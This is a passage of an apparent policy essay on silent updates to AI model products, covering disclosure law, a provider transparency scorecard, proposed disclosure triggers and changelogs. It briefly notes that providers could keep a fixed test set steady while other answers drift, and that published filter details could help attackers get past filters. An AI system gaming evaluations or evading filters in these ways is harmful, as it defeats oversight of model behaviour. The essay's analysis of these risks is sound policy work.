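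The report must include the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A subscriber is unlikely to learn from such a report why her letters have become dull.

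Large developers also set their own criteria for when a modification is substantial. They must publish these criteria in a safety framework, but the law sets no threshold. A company could therefore treat every new system prompt as too small to report, as long as it followed its own criteria.

It can be hard to hold a company to rules it wrote itself. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it had complied and that the wording of its own framework was ambiguous. That case concerned a new model, but a company could give the same answer about an update.

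In May, OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU Code. The framework's section on "change management" covers changes to the framework itself. Anthropic has proposed that transparency rules require companies to update their system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests, when they substantially modify a model. Someone would still have to decide which modifications count as substantial.

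### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Some providers publish more than the law demands. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, measures how much outsiders can find out. It scores nine companies that offer their own models through an API, using 29 questions worth up to 37 points in total. The questions include whether a customer can specify the exact model version she uses and how much notice she gets before the company retires it.

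The average was 16.4 points, or 44.4 percent of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest with 23 points, followed by Cohere with 22, Anthropic with 20 and Google with 18. xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek scored 15 each, AI21 scored 12 and Meta 8. Two questions about chat apps did not apply to Cohere, so it scored slightly higher than OpenAI as a percentage of the points available to each.

| What an outsider could find | Providers |
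|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to fix an exact snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-related changes marked in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot behind the chat app | 0 of 7 |
| A way to match the model being served to its published evaluation | 0 of 9 |

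Companies announced new models and prices much more reliably than changes in how existing models behaved. Only three got credit for describing such changes, although the paper's text puts the number at four. Of the seven companies with chat apps, only Mistral included its app's model updates in its developer changelog.

GPT-5 illustrates the last row of the table. OpenAI's safety report for the model gave results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers who used the API saw different names, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI did not specify in the report which of these snapshots it had tested. Anthropic was the only company to name the exact snapshot it had evaluated, but its customers still had to trust that the API was serving that snapshot with the same system prompt and filters.

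Abraham and Bucknall also looked at seven companies that host models and found two practices that others could copy. Replicate identifies each version with a content hash, a code calculated from the files that changes if the files change. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model, so customers don't have to guess about quantization. Customers still have to trust the host to run what it lists, but they have a specific claim to test.

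One person assigned all the scores. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported them but did not score the companies separately, so it is unclear how much two raters would have disagreed. The scores also rest only on public documents, terms of service and what the APIs returned. A company that tests every update carefully but publishes little would score badly, and an impressive changelog could still omit important changes. The ranking is therefore a guide to how much outsiders can learn, not to which company most often changes its models silently.

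Some of the scoring is strict. Six companies got no credit for allowing outsiders to benchmark their models, but only Cohere's terms explicitly prohibited it. The other five restricted the use of their services to develop competing products. Abraham and Bucknall argue that such terms could discourage testing, and they propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing. A researcher who publishes a ranking might reasonably worry about these terms, though a user who compares 50 letters with and without a favourite phrase is hardly developing a competing product.

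### Three triggers for disclosure

Laws that refer to "material" or "substantial" changes leave companies a lot of room to decide what qualifies. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers:

- **Capability:** the model's benchmark results or refusals shift by more than a set amount, or it gains a dangerous new ability. The provider must then repeat its full safety evaluation.
- **Drift:** the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a set amount. The provider must then update its documentation.
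- **Component:** the provider alters a part of the system such as the system prompt, a safety classifier, the router, the available tools or the computing budget for answers. It must then log the change within a fixed period.

They leave the exact thresholds open. The three changes that Anthropic described in April 2026 are a good test of the idea, because their causes and dates are known:

| Change to Claude Code | Capability trigger | Drift trigger | Component trigger |
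|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Unlikely, as results were only slightly worse | Possibly | Yes, as a change to the computing budget |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | Only if the tests included idle sessions | Only if the tests included idle sessions | Unclear |
| Length limit in the system prompt | Not at release, and perhaps not later | Probably, because the text became shorter | Yes |

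The component trigger works best here because nobody has to measure an effect first. Users could have learned about the length limit from a log entry on 16 April, before Anthropic knew the limit was a problem.

A company cannot log a bug it does not know about, but Anthropic knew it was going to remove older reasoning from idle sessions. An entry for 26 March mentioning this change would have given users who found Claude forgetful an obvious place to look for the cause. Abraham and Bucknall do not name the handling of conversation history in their list of components, so they would need to add it.

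Anthropic's tests would have set off the capability and drift triggers only if they ran in Claude Code with the default settings, not through the API. To catch the bug, they would also have needed to include a long pause. Companies could also learn to keep the answers to a known set of prompts steady while other answers drifted. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders a secret set, though they admit that neither would completely solve the problem.

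### Measures that could correct false beliefs

Different kinds of disclosure would help with different mistakes. Fixed model snapshots are most useful to developers who think a phrase has "worn off". If the phrase also does worse than before on the old snapshot, a newer model cannot be the reason, though chance or changes to the surrounding software could be. People who use chat apps usually cannot choose a snapshot.

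A dated changelog could stop users from thinking their wording fixed a problem that the provider fixed. Anthropic restored high effort in Claude Code on 7 April, and an entry for that date would have given another explanation for the improvement to the user who started using "Take your time and do this properly" the next day. To be useful, entries need to name the product as well as the model, and list reversals and fixes as well as new features.

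When a company introduces a change gradually, its change log needs to give the dates when the rollout began and ended. Ideally, each user could also see which version she has. Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude Code less intelligent, so that it can catch problems earlier. This is sensible, but it means that two colleagues may have different versions for longer.

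If providers published their system prompts, users could see when a model that seems lazy has been told to be brief. A user who adds "be thorough" to her prompts would then know which instruction she is countering and when she no longer needs the phrase. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only Anthropic and xAI published their system prompts in November 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not publish theirs for their leading models.

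xAI began publishing its prompts on GitHub after unauthorised changes to them, one of which led Grok to make racially charged statements in May 2025. Anthropic logs its revisions, and by November it had published three updates for Claude Sonnet 4. But its published prompts left out the descriptions of the tools available to the model, as Willison had found. A user who compares two published versions and finds no difference therefore cannot be sure that the instructions were the same.

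A label on each answer showing the model and effort level would help people who blame their wording for a weaker model's work. It has to name the model that answered, because the menu shows only what the user selected. With such a label, the Codex subscriber would not have had to turn on logging, and friends who swap advice could more easily notice that one has GPT-6 Sol and the other GPT-5.6 Luna. Of all these measures, a label would probably help ordinary users most, because they would see it while judging the answer.

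Incident reports can help users who blame themselves for a provider's fault and those who believe every decline is deliberate. The best reports give the start and end dates, the products affected, the symptoms and the share of requests involved. Anthropic's April 2026 report was detailed, but it came 50 days after the first of the three changes, which gave users plenty of time to develop rituals. A brief early notice that the company was investigating forgetfulness in long sessions would have been less informative, but it might have reached users before they developed them.

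Anthropic has also promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of tasks for each model, and to measure the effect of individual lines. These tests could prevent some faults from reaching users. Anthropic also created an X account, @ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions, but it will mainly reach people who already follow news about Claude Code.

### Objections to disclosure

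If a company explained exactly how it had changed a filter for cyberattacks, attackers could use the explanation to get around the filter. The company could still announce the date of the change and say that some harmless requests might go to another model. Under SB 53, developers can remove information from published documents to protect security or trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years. A changelog for chatbots could follow the same approach.

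Some system prompts are already public, which weakens the trade-secret argument for hiding them. xAI publishes its prompts under an open licence, and outsiders have extracted and published other companies' prompts. Chan suggests that the AI Office compare the prompts a company submits with the extracted ones. A router's rules are more sensitive because they could reveal how a company controls its costs, but users can judge an answer without them if they know which model wrote it.

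Companies also change their products constantly, and a duty to report every change would be expensive. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the cost, the extra exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for reporting changes. The comparison is limited because airlines do not usually get modified aircraft several times a week. It would be more practical to log small changes automatically in a form that software can read, and to notify users only of those likely to affect their work. Only two of the nine companies on the scorecard had a machine-readable changelog.

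However, providers have difficulty predicting which small changes will matter. Anthropic would probably have classed its length limit as minor, since it had found no harm in testing. Providers therefore have reason to log every change, even if they notify users of only a few.

Many people ignore notices. Most Claude Code users stayed on medium effort despite Anthropic's notices. Some may have read them and preferred faster answers, while others probably closed them to get on with their work. A log can still be useful with few readers, because one programmer who finds the relevant entry can post it in a forum where hundreds of others are discussing which phrase to add. Notices work better when they appear at the right moment, like Claude Code's message about "ultrathink".

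The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure does not remove random variation. A perfect changelog would not have helped the 216 imaginary users who each saw a useless phrase succeed three times in a row, because nothing had changed. It could even give people new false explanations. Suppose a provider logs 20 small changes in a 30-day month, each on a random day. The chance that at least one of them falls on the day of a user's bad answer or the day before is

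$$1 - \left(\frac{28}{30}\right)^{20} \approx 0.75$$

or about 75 percent. With only two changes a month, it would be about 13 percent. A user who consults the longer log after every disappointing letter will usually find something to blame, even if none of the changes affected her.

Providers could make log entries less misleading by stating which tasks a change affected and by how much. They could also show users how much answers vary when nothing has changed, for example by occasionally displaying two answers to the same prompt side by side. If the user who pleaded about her career had seen two different letters from her original request, she might have been less impressed by the letter she got after adding the plea.
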